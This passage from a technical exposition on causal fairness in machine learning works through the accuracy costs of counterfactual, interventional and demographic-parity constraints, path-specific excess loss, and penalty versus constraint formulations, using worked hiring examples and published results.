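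The minimum loss of accuracy also depends on group sizes. If 90% of the applicants were men, Var(A) would be 0.09, and so would the minimum increase in mean squared error. The loss would fall mainly on the women. The fair predictor would raise each woman's prediction by 0.9 and lower each man's by 0.1, which would add 0.81 to the women's mean squared error and 0.01 to the men's.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues use *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The same weighted average is optimal, and the cost is

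cost = I(A; Y | V),

the *conditional mutual information* between A and Y. It measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows V. Suppose that, among equal numbers of men and women with the same background causes, 80% of the men and 60% of the women would do the job well. The fair prediction is 0.7 for everyone, and the average loss rises from 0.587 to 0.611, a cost of 0.024. If the company wanted only a yes or a no, it would predict "yes" for all of them with or without the constraint, and 30% of the predictions would be wrong either way. The same constraint can therefore have a cost under one loss function and none under another.

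### The cost of interventional fairness

Interventional fairness allows more predictors than counterfactual fairness, so it requires giving up no more accuracy than counterfactual fairness does. With no admissible attributes, it amounts to demographic parity if A has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden causes with the features. The minimum drop in accuracy is then the same as for demographic parity, which Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently derived for squared loss.

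The best unconstrained predictions are distributed differently among women and men. Demographic parity requires the same distribution for both groups, so some predictions have to change. Changing a prediction from its best value raises the expected squared error by the square of the change. The minimum increase in error under demographic parity is therefore the smallest average squared change that gives both groups the same distribution.

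The *squared Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average squared movement that turns one into the other. For numbers on a line, keeping them in order minimises this average: the lowest prediction in one distribution moves to the lowest in the other, and so on up to the highest. The *Wasserstein barycentre* is the distribution with the smallest sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. The optimal fair predictions have this distribution, and the accuracy lost equals this minimum weighted sum.

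With two groups, the optimal fair predictor averages the groups' unconstrained predictions at a person's rank, weighted by group size. This is Generali Lince and colleagues' rank correction without the grouping by ability. If Q₁(t) and Q₀(t) are the unconstrained predictions at rank t in the two groups, the same algebra as before gives

cost = Var(A) · the average over all ranks t of (Q₁(t) − Q₀(t))².

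In the running example, the unconstrained predictions have the same spread in both groups but are centred on 0 for women and 1 for men, so the gap is 1 at every rank. The smallest possible increase in error is again 0.25. Even under the looser criterion, the error cannot fall below 1.25.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. If a minority makes up 20% of the candidates, and a typical minority candidate has a market salary of 40,000 while the majority candidate with the same rank has 50,000, both would get a fair salary of 48,000. They point out that the employer then pays more for such a pair, here 96,000 instead of 90,000. But there are four majority candidates for each minority candidate. The minority candidate gets 8,000 more and each of the four gets 2,000 less, so the total for the whole pool would stay the same.

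Both formulas for the accuracy loss multiply Var(A) by an average squared gap between matched predictions, and they differ only in how people are matched. The formula for counterfactual fairness matches each person with their own counterfactual, while the one for demographic parity matches them with whoever has the same rank in the other group. Matching by rank gives the smallest possible average squared gap, so interventional fairness never loses more accuracy than counterfactual fairness. Under the assumptions of both results, the losses are equal exactly when changing A would leave everyone's rank the same.

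The barycentre result applies to squared loss and requires that the predictor can use A and that each group's unconstrained predictions are spread out, without many people sharing the same value. Suppose all women have identical records and a best prediction of 0, while half the men have a best prediction of −1 and the other half 1. If the groups are equally large, the formula implies that parity adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. But a predictor that treats identical records identically must give all women the same number, so under parity all men must get that number too, which adds at least 0.5. To reach 0.25, the predictor has to choose between −1/2 and 1/2 at random for each woman, with equal probability. Le Gouic and colleagues allow such randomised predictors, and Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to each prediction to break ties.

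If A has causes, demographic parity can reduce accuracy more than interventional fairness does. Suppose region of birth influences both religion and the outcome, and religion influences nothing. A predictor based on region is then interventionally fair with respect to religion and loses no accuracy. It still violates demographic parity if members of different religions tend to come from different regions.

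Both formulas also assume unlimited data. With limited data, estimating the fair predictor adds a further loss. Generali Lince and colleagues, who require equal distributions among people of the same ability, prove that in the worst case no method can make this estimation error shrink faster than the inverse cube root of the number of records. For demographic parity, Chzhen and colleagues measure the remaining unfairness by the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions. They show that this gap is on average at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of unlabelled records from the smaller group. With 9,999 such records, the limit is 0.06.

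### When every prediction changes sign

The costs of interventional and counterfactual fairness can differ a great deal. Keep the running example as it is, but let performance be

Y = (2A − 1)U + e.

For men, 2A − 1 is 1, so being strong relative to other men improves performance. For women it is −1, so being strong relative to other women worsens performance by the same amount. No real job is likely to work this way, but the example separates the two criteria completely.

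The unconstrained predictor is (2A − 1)(D − 2A), which equals U for men and −U for women. Its error is 1. Since U is symmetric around zero, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The unconstrained predictor is therefore already interventionally fair, so requiring exact fairness does not reduce accuracy.

Yet a change of sex would reverse the sign of every applicant's prediction. A woman with U = 1.5 gets −1.5 and would have got 1.5 as a man. A counterfactually fair predictor must give the same number in both cases, and the best choice is the average of the two predictions, which is always 0. This raises the error to 2, an increase of 1. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the same increase, since the gap between the two expected outcomes is 2U, the average of (2U)² is 4, and Var(A) is 1/4.

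Generali Lince and colleagues tested a related case on synthetic data. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1, the single score is ability plus noise in one group and minus ability plus noise in the other, and the outcome is almost equal to the score. They divided the root mean squared error of each of three fair methods by that of the unconstrained predictor. The ratio was 85.34 for Chzhen and colleagues' demographic parity method, 100.99 for their own counterfactually fair method and 110.67 for a predictor that used only ability, a non-descendant. The ratios are large because the unconstrained predictor makes almost no error. They are close to the theoretical ratios of about 87, 100 and 112, which correspond to lowest mean squared errors of 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12.

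| Lowest mean squared error | Unconstrained | Interventionally fair | Counterfactually fair | Non-descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Sign-change example | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Synthetic test of Generali Lince and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The sign-change example shows a weakness of interventional fairness as a standard. If a company hired the top tenth of applicants by the unconstrained prediction, it would hire a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women, but these would be the strongest men and the weakest women. Every person hired would have been rejected had their sex been different. A woman with U = 1.5 would be rejected, though she would have got the job as a man. Interventional fairness still holds, because a woman with U = −1.5 gains as much from being a woman as the first woman loses.

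Someone who cares mainly about a group's share of jobs or loans might reasonably accept the unconstrained predictor here. Its predictions are right about each applicant's expected performance, neither sex does worse overall, and the counterfactually fair alternative is useless because it gives everyone the same score. But a small loss of accuracy from imposing interventional fairness does not show that the sensitive attribute has little influence on individual predictions. Comparing the groups' predictions among people with similar values of the non-descendants is a partial safeguard, and would reveal the reversal if U were observed.

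### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are nearly the same. They relied on the familiar result that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background causes are independent of A. They also made the controversial claim that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair.

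The modification relabels the predictor's output as an estimate of a person's background causes, then defines a new predictor that returns this estimate. Intervening on A does not change background causes, so the new predictor's output does not change either, and it is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a number a background cause does not make it one. In the sign-change example, the woman's score of −1.5 is computed from her sex and her strength. Both would have been different if she had been a man, and according to the causal model her score would have been 1.5. Yet because the unconstrained predictor satisfies demographic parity, we could call −1.5 her background cause and declare that she would have kept it as a man.

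Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once a causal model is specified. Their result covers the case where only the predictor is given and they can choose the model. On that reading the theorem is correct but not very informative, because a causal model chosen to make a predictor look fair is no evidence about how the predictor would have treated anyone.

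Silva also gives a counterexample in which the causal graph is known and simple. A binary attribute A influences a single feature X, and nothing influences both. Each person has two potential values of X, one for A = 0 and one for A = 1, which are normally distributed with correlation ρ across people. The predictor subtracts the group's mean from X and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it satisfies demographic parity. The average squared difference between a person's two predictions is 2(1 − ρ), so the predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. We only ever see one of the two values for each person, so we could not estimate ρ even from an experiment that assigned A at random.

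Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are easy to confuse because they often coincide in simple models. If X = A + noise, with the same noise term whatever the value of A, a linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity must use X − A, which is the noise, so it is also counterfactually fair. Silva argues that this agreement comes from the assumption about the noise, not from demographic parity itself.

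Rosenblatt and Witter supported their case with the law school data, where a residual method like the one in the previous section had a root mean squared error of 0.908 and two simple methods for demographic parity had errors of 0.919 and 0.921. But the residual method's predictions clearly differed between groups defined by race and sex, so it did not satisfy demographic parity. Silva replies that this is a fault of the fitted causal model, not of the definition of counterfactual fairness. If the model had been right, the residuals would have been independent of race and sex. Because the residuals still carried information about race and sex, the method's lower error does not show that counterfactual fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy.

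A failure of demographic parity can thus be a sign that a predictor is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* makes the same point for models without hidden common causes, where a test that rejects demographic parity also rejects counterfactual fairness, though passing the test does not show that the predictor treats individuals fairly.

Even the uncontroversial half of the argument can fail when the data cover only a selected group. Fawkes and colleagues prove that counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if, within the selected group, A is independent of the features people would have had under each value of A. Suppose only people with a measured strength above 1 apply to the construction company. Women then apply only if U > 1, and men only if U > −1. The fair predictor N + U + 1/2 would still give each person the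 same score if their sex were different, but women who apply score about 1.24 higher on average than men who apply. Forcing the two score distributions to match would make the predictor counterfactually unfair.

Fawkes and colleagues nevertheless agree with part of the sceptical case. If a model wrongly assumes independent noise terms, a predictor that is counterfactually fair under that model satisfies demographic parity on the data, but in their view it offers no further causal guarantee. This criticism concerns how people apply counterfactual fairness, and does not make the definition equivalent to demographic parity. Some later work still treats the two as equivalent, including *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

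The dispute matters here because the least accuracy lost to counterfactual fairness can depend on assumptions that no data can check. In the sign-change example, if a man's strength were really 2 − U instead of 2 + U, and performance were −U + e for everyone, the observed data would look the same. The unconstrained predictor would also be the same, but it would equal −U for both sexes, so it would be counterfactually fair and the loss would be 0 instead of 1. Interventional fairness loses no accuracy in either model.

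## Which causal paths the cost comes from

The minimum cost is one number for the whole predictor. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide it among causal paths to show how much comes from removing each of the sensitive attribute's influences. They assume the sensitive attribute, A, is binary and sort the other inputs into non-descendants, which may correlate with A, and *mediators*, which are descendants of A that may influence the outcome. They also assume no hidden common causes, except any that link A to the non-descendants.

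The running example breaks that last assumption, because U influences both strength and performance. So suppose instead that strength itself improves performance, and that the company measures performance by a supervisor's rating, which favours men by one point:

D = 2A + U,

Y = N + D + A + e.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Sex now affects the rating along two paths, directly and through strength. To separate them, we imagine people whom the supervisor rates as men but who have the strength they would have had as women. Write Y(a, D(a′)) for the rating when the supervisor responds to the value a and strength responds to a′. Then

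direct effect = E[Y(1, D(0))] − E[Y(0, D(0))],

indirect effect = E[Y(1, D(0))] − E[Y(1, D(1))].

The direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −2. The indirect effect is negative because it is defined by changing strength from the male value back to the female one.

The *spurious effect* is the average rating among people with A = a minus the average rating if A were set to a for everyone, E[Y | A = a] − E[Y(a)], where Y(a) is the rating under do(A = a). It is zero in this example, but it would not be if the men in the pool were older and age raised ratings. The gap between the groups' average ratings equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect, plus the difference between the two groups' spurious effects. In the example, this is 1 − (−2) + 0 = 3.

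Plečko and Bareinboim close a path by requiring the sensitive attribute's average effect on the prediction along that path to be zero. Along every open path, the attribute's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome, so that the predictor does not amplify a disparity that someone has judged acceptable. Interventional fairness does not require this match, and it does not restrict spurious effects.

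### Excess loss, one path at a time

The *path-specific excess loss* is how much the lowest achievable loss rises when one more kind of path is closed. The *total excess loss* is how much it rises from the unconstrained predictor to the predictor with all three kinds closed. For linear predictors in the example, which has no spurious effect to remove, the losses are as follows.

| Closed paths | Best linear predictor | Mean squared error | Gap in mean prediction |
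|---|---|---|---|
| None | N + D + A | 1 | 3 |
| Direct | N + D + 1/2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Indirect | N + A + 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | N + 3/2 | 4.25 | 0 |

Plečko and Bareinboim's main theorem is that the total excess loss is the sum of the path-specific excess losses. This holds because each step's excess loss is the difference between the losses of two neighbouring predictors, so the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. Closing the direct path adds 0.25 to the loss, and then closing the indirect path adds 3, for a total of 3.25.

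The split depends on the order in which the paths are closed. If the company closes the indirect path first, that path accounts for 2 of the cost and the direct path for the remaining 1.25. Squared error penalises one large miss more than two small ones, so each path's share is larger when it is closed second. With three kinds of path there are six possible orders, and Plečko and Bareinboim average over all of them. They prove that this average is the *Shapley value*, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In the example, the direct path's share is 0.75 and the indirect path's is 2.5.

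The method also works for finer divisions, such as one path per mediator, but it needs a separate predictor for every combination of closed paths. Three kinds of path require eight predictors, and ten paths require 1,024.

Closing another path can even lower the error. Suppose the supervisor marks men down by a point, so that Y = N + D − A + e. A predictor with only the indirect path closed must still mark men down, although men get higher ratings on average, and its error is 3. Closing the direct path as well lowers the error to 2.25.

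### How much of the excess loss is avoidable

In the original version of the example, where the supervisor favours men, the total excess loss of 3.25 is more than interventional fairness requires. The predictor N + D − 2A + 3/2, which subtracts the effect of sex on strength as before, is interventionally fair and has an error of 3.25, which is an excess loss of 2.25. Closing each path separately rules out this kind of offsetting, so the linear predictor has to drop strength altogether, which adds the other 1. Part of the excess loss that the split assigns to the indirect path therefore comes from discarding U.

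Nonlinear predictors can avoid most of this extra loss of accuracy, because the definition restricts only average effects. In the example, the best predictor with both paths closed has an error of about 3.29. It uses strength within each sex and adds a large bonus for very weak men. Few men are that weak, so the bonus hardly affects accuracy. But the definition also averages over imaginary men with women's strength, many of whom would get the bonus, and this brings the average effects to zero. A small neural network may not find this solution. Still, the measured loss of accuracy from closing a path depends partly on how flexible the predictor is, and a predictor can satisfy the definition while treating some individuals strangely.

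### The causal fairness/utility ratio

A decision-maker may want to know which path gives the largest reduction in disparity for the accuracy lost. Plečko and Bareinboim define the *causal fairness/utility ratio* of a path as

ratio = average change in the gap / average excess loss,

with both averages taken over the possible orders. The change is the gap in mean prediction after closing the path minus the gap before, so a reduction in a positive gap counts as negative. If the average excess loss is zero, they set the ratio to zero.

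In the example, the ratio is −1/0.75 ≈ −1.3 for the direct path and −2/2.5 = −0.8 for the indirect path. The larger the ratio's magnitude, the more disparity closing the path removes for each unit of accuracy lost.

The ratio can mislead when read without its two components. Because of the convention for zero, a path that the company could close without increasing the loss gets the same ratio as one whose closure doesn't change the gap. If the supervisor marks men down, closing the direct path first would widen the gap from 1 to 2, yet the path's average excess loss of −0.25 and ratio of −4 make closing it look very worthwhile. Ratios also can't be compared between studies that measure loss in different units.

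### Training the predictors

To estimate these losses from data, Plečko and Bareinboim train a neural network to minimise the prediction loss plus a weight λ times the sum of squared differences between the predictor's effects and their targets. The target is zero for a closed path and the effect on the actual outcome for an open one.

If λ is too small, the predictor violates the constraints on new data, and if it is too large, it reduces accuracy more than necessary. The method therefore searches for a suitable λ by repeatedly halving a range of values. At each step, it trains a network with λ at the middle of the range, then tests on separate data whether any effect differs significantly from its target. If one does, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.

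This procedure may understate the loss of accuracy. A test on a small sample often fails to detect a real violation, and the search would then choose a weight that leaves some unfairness in place.

### Results on three datasets

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three public datasets, each with an invented decision-maker.

The first dataset is 2018 data from the US Census Bureau, used to predict salaries without unfairness by sex. The non-descendants of sex are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are family status, education and work-related information. Loss is the root mean squared error of the logarithm of salary. Closing the direct path reduced the gap between men and women by 0.2, about two thirds of the total, and raised the loss by at most 0.01. Closing the indirect path reduced the gap by 0.15 but raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.07, depending on the order in which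 the paths were closed. Closing the spurious path widened the gap by 0.06 and raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.03. The hypothetical employer chose to close only the direct path.

The second dataset, COMPAS, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and race is the sensitive attribute. Age and sex are the non-descendants, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are the mediators. Loss is 1 minus the AUROC, where the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The third dataset covers credit card customers. The task is to predict default, sex is the sensitive attribute, and the loss is the same. The mediators are marital status, education, employment and financial history.

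| Dataset | Direct path | Indirect path | Spurious path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: rise in loss | 0 to 0.01 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Census: change in gap | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| COMPAS: rise in loss | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS: change in gap | about +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Credit: rise in loss | about 0 | 0.05 | about 0 |
| Credit: change in gap | about 0 | −0.015 | about 0 |

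Closing the indirect path reduced accuracy the most in all three datasets, as expected, since the mediators include much of what predicts the outcome. It also reduced disparity the most in COMPAS and the credit data, but not in the census data. In COMPAS, closing the spurious path removed slightly more disparity per point of AUROC lost. It reduced disparity by 3 points and AUROC by 6, while closing the indirect path reduced them by 5 and 12. Interventional fairness would leave the spurious path open and so avoid the accuracy loss from closing it.

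The smallest costs are mostly noise. In the May 2024 version of the paper, Plečko and Bareinboim report costs between −0.01 and 0.02 for closing the direct path in the census data, and between −0.04 and 0 in COMPAS. The changes in the gap are more reliable. In both datasets, they did not differ significantly from the changes predicted from the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the outcome itself.

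Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" from a causal perspective. The credit data support this only for the indirect path. Blocking the other two paths barely reduced accuracy because sex had almost no effect along them.

### Admitting a mediator

Declaring a mediator admissible allows the predictor to use the paths that run through it. In the supervisor example, if strength is admissible, the company has to block only the direct path, and the cost falls from 3.25 to 0.25. The invented bank in the credit example likewise judged the mediators legitimate because they reflected customers' spending behaviour, so it kept the unconstrained predictor and lost no accuracy.

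The paths that reopen depend on the graph. In an example from *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), sensitive attributes influence salary directly, through education, and through a third variable. Admitting education permits every path through education, including one that continues through the third variable, but not the path through the third variable alone.

The usual argument for admitting a mediator is that it is relevant to the job. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 restricts employment practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage, an effect called *disparate impact*. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps of a typical case. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate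 business goal, a defence known as *business necessity*. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal.

Another argument is that discarding a relevant test is unfair to the applicants who do well on it. According to *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025), the US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument when it ruled for a group of firefighters. It held that discarding an objective performance test only because groups passed at different rates violated the rights of those who had benefited from the test.

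Path-specific excess loss is relevant to the business necessity defence because it measures what an employer would lose by closing a path. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the European Court of Justice has in some rulings accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification. How large the loss must be is disputed. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) contrasts a broad reading, on which anything that increases profits can count as necessary, with a narrow one, on which a competitive firm should absorb a modest cost. Almost any positive excess loss would justify keeping a path on the broad reading, but the census figures would not justify keeping the direct path on the narrow one.

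The comparison also has to use the best available alternative. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes an argument that business necessity makes little sense as a defence when many equally accurate models exist, because some of them will probably be less discriminatory. Similarly, a company that cites an accuracy loss of 3.25 for dropping the strength test overstates the loss needed to remove the gap, because subtracting the effect of sex would remove the same gap with a loss of 2.25.

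People can reasonably disagree about which mediators to admit. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tested language models that score job applications. They treated education and work experience as business necessities, and names and addresses as proxies for race or sex, but they describe this as only one plausible division. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) treat prior offences in COMPAS as a business necessity, with race and age as the sensitive attributes. Like Plečko and Bareinboim, they want the predictor to reproduce the legitimate influence of an admitted attribute. They show that sometimes no predictor can both do this and close the forbidden paths, in which case their algorithm looks for a compromise.

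Without that extra requirement, an admitted mediator can reintroduce part of a forbidden effect. If the company admits strength and leaves out sex, the most accurate predictor is N + D + p(D), where p(D) is again the probability that someone with strength D is a man. This predictor satisfies interventional fairness with strength admissible, and its cost is only 0.11. The cost is lower because the predictor uses strength as a clue to sex, and so to the supervisor's bias. As a result, strength accounts for a gap of 2.55 points in the predictions, compared with 2 points in the actual ratings.

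A more basic objection is that the mediator may result from past discrimination. Suppose D measures experience of heavy work rather than strength, and women have less of it because earlier employers refused to hire them. The equations stay the same, and experience still improves performance. Using experience as a predictor helps the company predict well, but it also disadvantages the same women again because of the earlier employers' discrimination. The prior offences in COMPAS raise a similar problem if the police were more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour.

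Excess loss cannot settle this dispute, because it is the same whether the difference in experience comes from discrimination or from free choice. High excess loss means that a mediator is useful for prediction, which both sides can accept. They disagree about whether the women or the company should bear the consequences of the earlier discrimination.

The company can also admit only part of the effect. If earlier employers' refusals account for half of the difference in experience, it can subtract that half and use N + D − A + 1. With the direct path closed as well, this raises the error by 1, compared with 0.25 for admitting experience in full and 2.25 for subtracting the whole effect of sex. But someone has to estimate how much of the difference the refusals caused. *Causal Humility* (2026) points out that claims about which mediators are legitimate depend heavily on the validity of the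 causal model behind them, and dividing a single mediator requires an even more detailed model.

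## Trading accuracy against fairness when the causal graph is known

The company that subtracts half of the effect of sex on experience considers the other half legitimate. A company might also tolerate some influence that it considers illegitimate, because removing all of it would make the predictions much less accurate. It then has to decide how much unfairness to accept and train a predictor accordingly.

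If we know the causal graph and there are no hidden common causes, we can measure the unfairness of any candidate predictor during training. We set the sensitive attribute A to each of its values in turn, draw its descendants from their distributions given their causes, and compare the resulting predictions.

### A limit or a price

There are two standard ways to state the compromise. The *constraint form* sets a limit ε on unfairness:

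minimise loss, subject to unfairness ≤ ε.

The *penalty form* sets a price λ, the penalty weight:

minimise loss + λ × unfairness.

Suppose we plot the lowest achievable loss against the unfairness we allow. In the constraint form, we choose a point on this curve by setting its level of unfairness. In the penalty form, we choose a point by setting the curve's slope there, so that removing a little more unfairness would raise the loss by λ per unit.

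In the running example, let g be the gap in mean prediction between do(A = 1) and do(A = 0). The unconstrained predictor N + D − A has a gap of 1, so a company that allows a gap of g has to remove 1 − g. The cheapest way is to lower every man's prediction by (1 − g)/2 and raise every woman's by the same amount. The expected squared error rises by the square of the change, so the lowest possible loss is

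1 + (1 − g)²/4.

Halving the gap raises the loss by 0.0625, and removing the other half raises it by a further 0.1875. Generali Lince and colleagues prove a similar result for their measure of unfairness, the squared Wasserstein distance among people of equal ability. The curve has the same shape if we plot the loss against the square root of this measure. The best predictor under a limit on unfairness is a weighted average of the unconstrained predictor and the best fair one, so a company can move along the curve without retraining anything. An equal mixture halves the square root, so it leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and raises the loss by a quarter as much as removing all of it would.

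They also give a rule for choosing the mixture so that unfairness very probably stays within a budget. The rule is cautious. With two equal groups, predictions between −1 and 1 and a smoothness constant of 1, it needs about 2.6 million records before it guarantees any budget below 1, the largest unfairness possible. With less data, it makes more sense to try several mixtures and measure their unfairness on separate records.

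In the penalty form, the solution depends on how the penalty treats small gaps. With a squared penalty, we minimise 1 + (1 − g)²/4 + λg², and the solution is g = 1/(1 + 4λ), which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. With the absolute penalty λ|g|, the solution is g = max(0, 1 − 2λ), which is exactly zero from λ = 1/2 upwards.

| λ | Gap with the squared penalty | Gap with the absolute penalty |
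|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0 |

Closing a gap of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. It reduces the squared penalty term by only 0.0001λ, but the absolute penalty term by 0.01λ. Anyone who needs the gap to be zero should therefore use the absolute penalty or the constraint form. If a squared penalty is used, the remaining gap should be reported, because λ alone is a poor measure of fairness. The weight needed also depends on the units. If the company recorded performance in tenths of a point, the absolute penalty would need a weight of 5 instead of 1/2 to close the gap.

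### Points that no penalty weight reaches

A function is *convex* if its value at a weighted average of two inputs is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at those inputs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, explain that the two forms trace the same curve if the loss and the unfairness are both convex. Both are convex in the running example when we measure unfairness by the absolute gap in means.

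Without convexity, the penalty form can miss part of the curve. Suppose the company has to choose among three ready-made predictors:

| Predictor | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| R | 0 | 1.25 |

If the company limited the gap to 0.5 and chose the most accurate predictor within that limit, it would choose Q. With a penalty on the absolute gap, weighted by λ, Q beats P only if λ is above 0.4 and beats R only if λ is below 0.1, so no value of λ selects Q. A coin toss between P and R would have the same average gap as Q and a lower average loss, 1.125, but half the time the company would use P, with its full gap.

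The same thing happens with smooth functions. Ramirez and colleagues consider minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c·sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, where sin x is 0 and lower than necessary.

Fairness measures that compare whole distributions are not convex in general. In the sign-change example, one predictor predicts U for men and −U for women, and another predicts U for everyone. Both are interventionally fair, but their average predicts U for men and 0 for women, which is unfair. The curve of Generali Lince and colleagues is still convex because they use squared loss and allow every possible predictor. Convexity is not guaranteed when the class of predictors is restricted.

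An alternative is the *Lagrangian method*, which adjusts λ during training, raising it when unfairness exceeds the limit and lowering it when unfairness is below the limit. In the running example with a limit of 0.2 on the absolute gap, λ would settle at 0.4. Ramirez and colleagues tested this method on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, while the Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight, so the comparison mainly shows that fixed weights need more trial and error, and each trial requires a full training run.

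The Lagrangian method converges on the cosine example only with damping. A predictor that meets the limit on the training data may exceed it on new data, though this is equally true of penalties.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference the company is willing to trade away. For a firm requirement they prefer a constraint, partly because it makes the company more accountable. Raising ε visibly relaxes the standard, whereas a company can pass off lowering λ as routine tuning.

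### What a limit on the mean gap misses

In the running example, the choice of measure hardly matters. If the best predictor has a gap of g, a change of sex shifts the whole distribution of predictions by g, and each person's prediction too. To separate the measures, suppose that strength relative to one's own sex improves men's performance but makes no difference to women's:

Y = N + AU + e, with D = 2A + U as before.

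The unconstrained predictor predicts N for women and N + U for men. Both groups have a mean prediction of 0, so limiting the gap between the means would not change the predictor. But men's predictions vary more, so if the company hired the top tenth of the pool, it would hire about 14% of the men and 6% of the women.

| Requirement | Prediction for women | Prediction for men | Mean squared error |
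|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equal means | N | N + U | 1 |
| Equal distributions | 1.21N | 0.85(N + U) | 1.04 |
| Same prediction for each person under either sex | N + U/2 | N + U/2 | 1.25 |
| Non-descendants only | N | N | 1.5 |

Matching the distributions would make the hiring rates equal at every cut-off, with an accuracy loss of only 0.04. Counterfactual fairness, which protects each individual, leads to a loss six times as large, because this loss includes every difference between a person's two expected outcomes, even when these differences cancel across the population.

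Matching distributions requires a way to measure how far apart they are. Besides the Wasserstein distance, a common choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which we can estimate directly from samples. It uses a *kernel* k, a function that scores how similar two predictions are:

MMD² = E[k(Y₁, Y₁′)] + E[k(Y₀, Y₀′)] − 2E[k(Y₁, Y₀)].

Here Y₁ and Y₁′ are independent draws of the prediction under do(A = 1), and Y₀ and Y₀′ are independent draws under do(A = 0). If k multiplies its two inputs, MMD² is the squared difference in means and does not detect any other difference between the distributions. If k is a bell-shaped function of the distance between its inputs, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. Like the penalty on g², a penalty on MMD² has the weakness of becoming very flat near zero.

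Zuo and colleagues define *ε-approximate interventional fairness* as a limit of ε on the difference between the two interventional distributions at each value y. This limits the difference in probabilities for a yes-or-no prediction, but for a continuous prediction it has to limit the difference in densities, which can be a very weak requirement. The density of N + U never exceeds 0.29, so with ε = 0.3 a predictor could add any amount to the men's predictions and still pass. Their training objective instead adds λ times a distance between the whole distributions.

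### Limits on chosen paths

A company can also limit only the influence that travels along certain paths. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) consider a construction firm that hires partly on a strength test. Gender influences the test result and the number of children an applicant has. They treat the path through the test as acceptable, but not the direct path or the one through children. They then fit a model of the data by solving

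maximise likelihood, subject to ε₁ ≤ estimated effect along the forbidden paths ≤ ε₂,

where the likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. The solution describes a "fair world" that resembles the actual one as closely as the limits allow. In the COMPAS data, for example, they treated prior convictions as acceptable and looked at the direct effect of race. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They required this factor to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

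In a linear model without interactions, the direct effect is the coefficient of A, so the constraint limits one coefficient. In general, the direct effect is a complicated function of many parameters.

A further problem is that new applicants come from the actual world, not the fair one. To make a prediction for a new applicant, Nabi and Shpitser use only the features whose distributions the constraint left unchanged, and average over the rest. If the fitting procedure altered the distribution of strength, two applicants who differ only in strength would get the same prediction. Nabi and Shpitser think that ignoring some information in this way is unavoidable. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also discusses this problem.

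### Closed-form solutions

The difficulty disappears if we constrain the predictor and leave the model of the data as it is. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, do this with a general framework that they developed with two other statisticians, Hejazi and van der Laan. Let Θ be the average effect of A on the unconstrained prediction along the forbidden paths. Let G be the *gradient* of that effect, which measures how strongly the effect responds to a change in the prediction for each kind of person. Under squared loss, the best predictor with no average effect along those paths is

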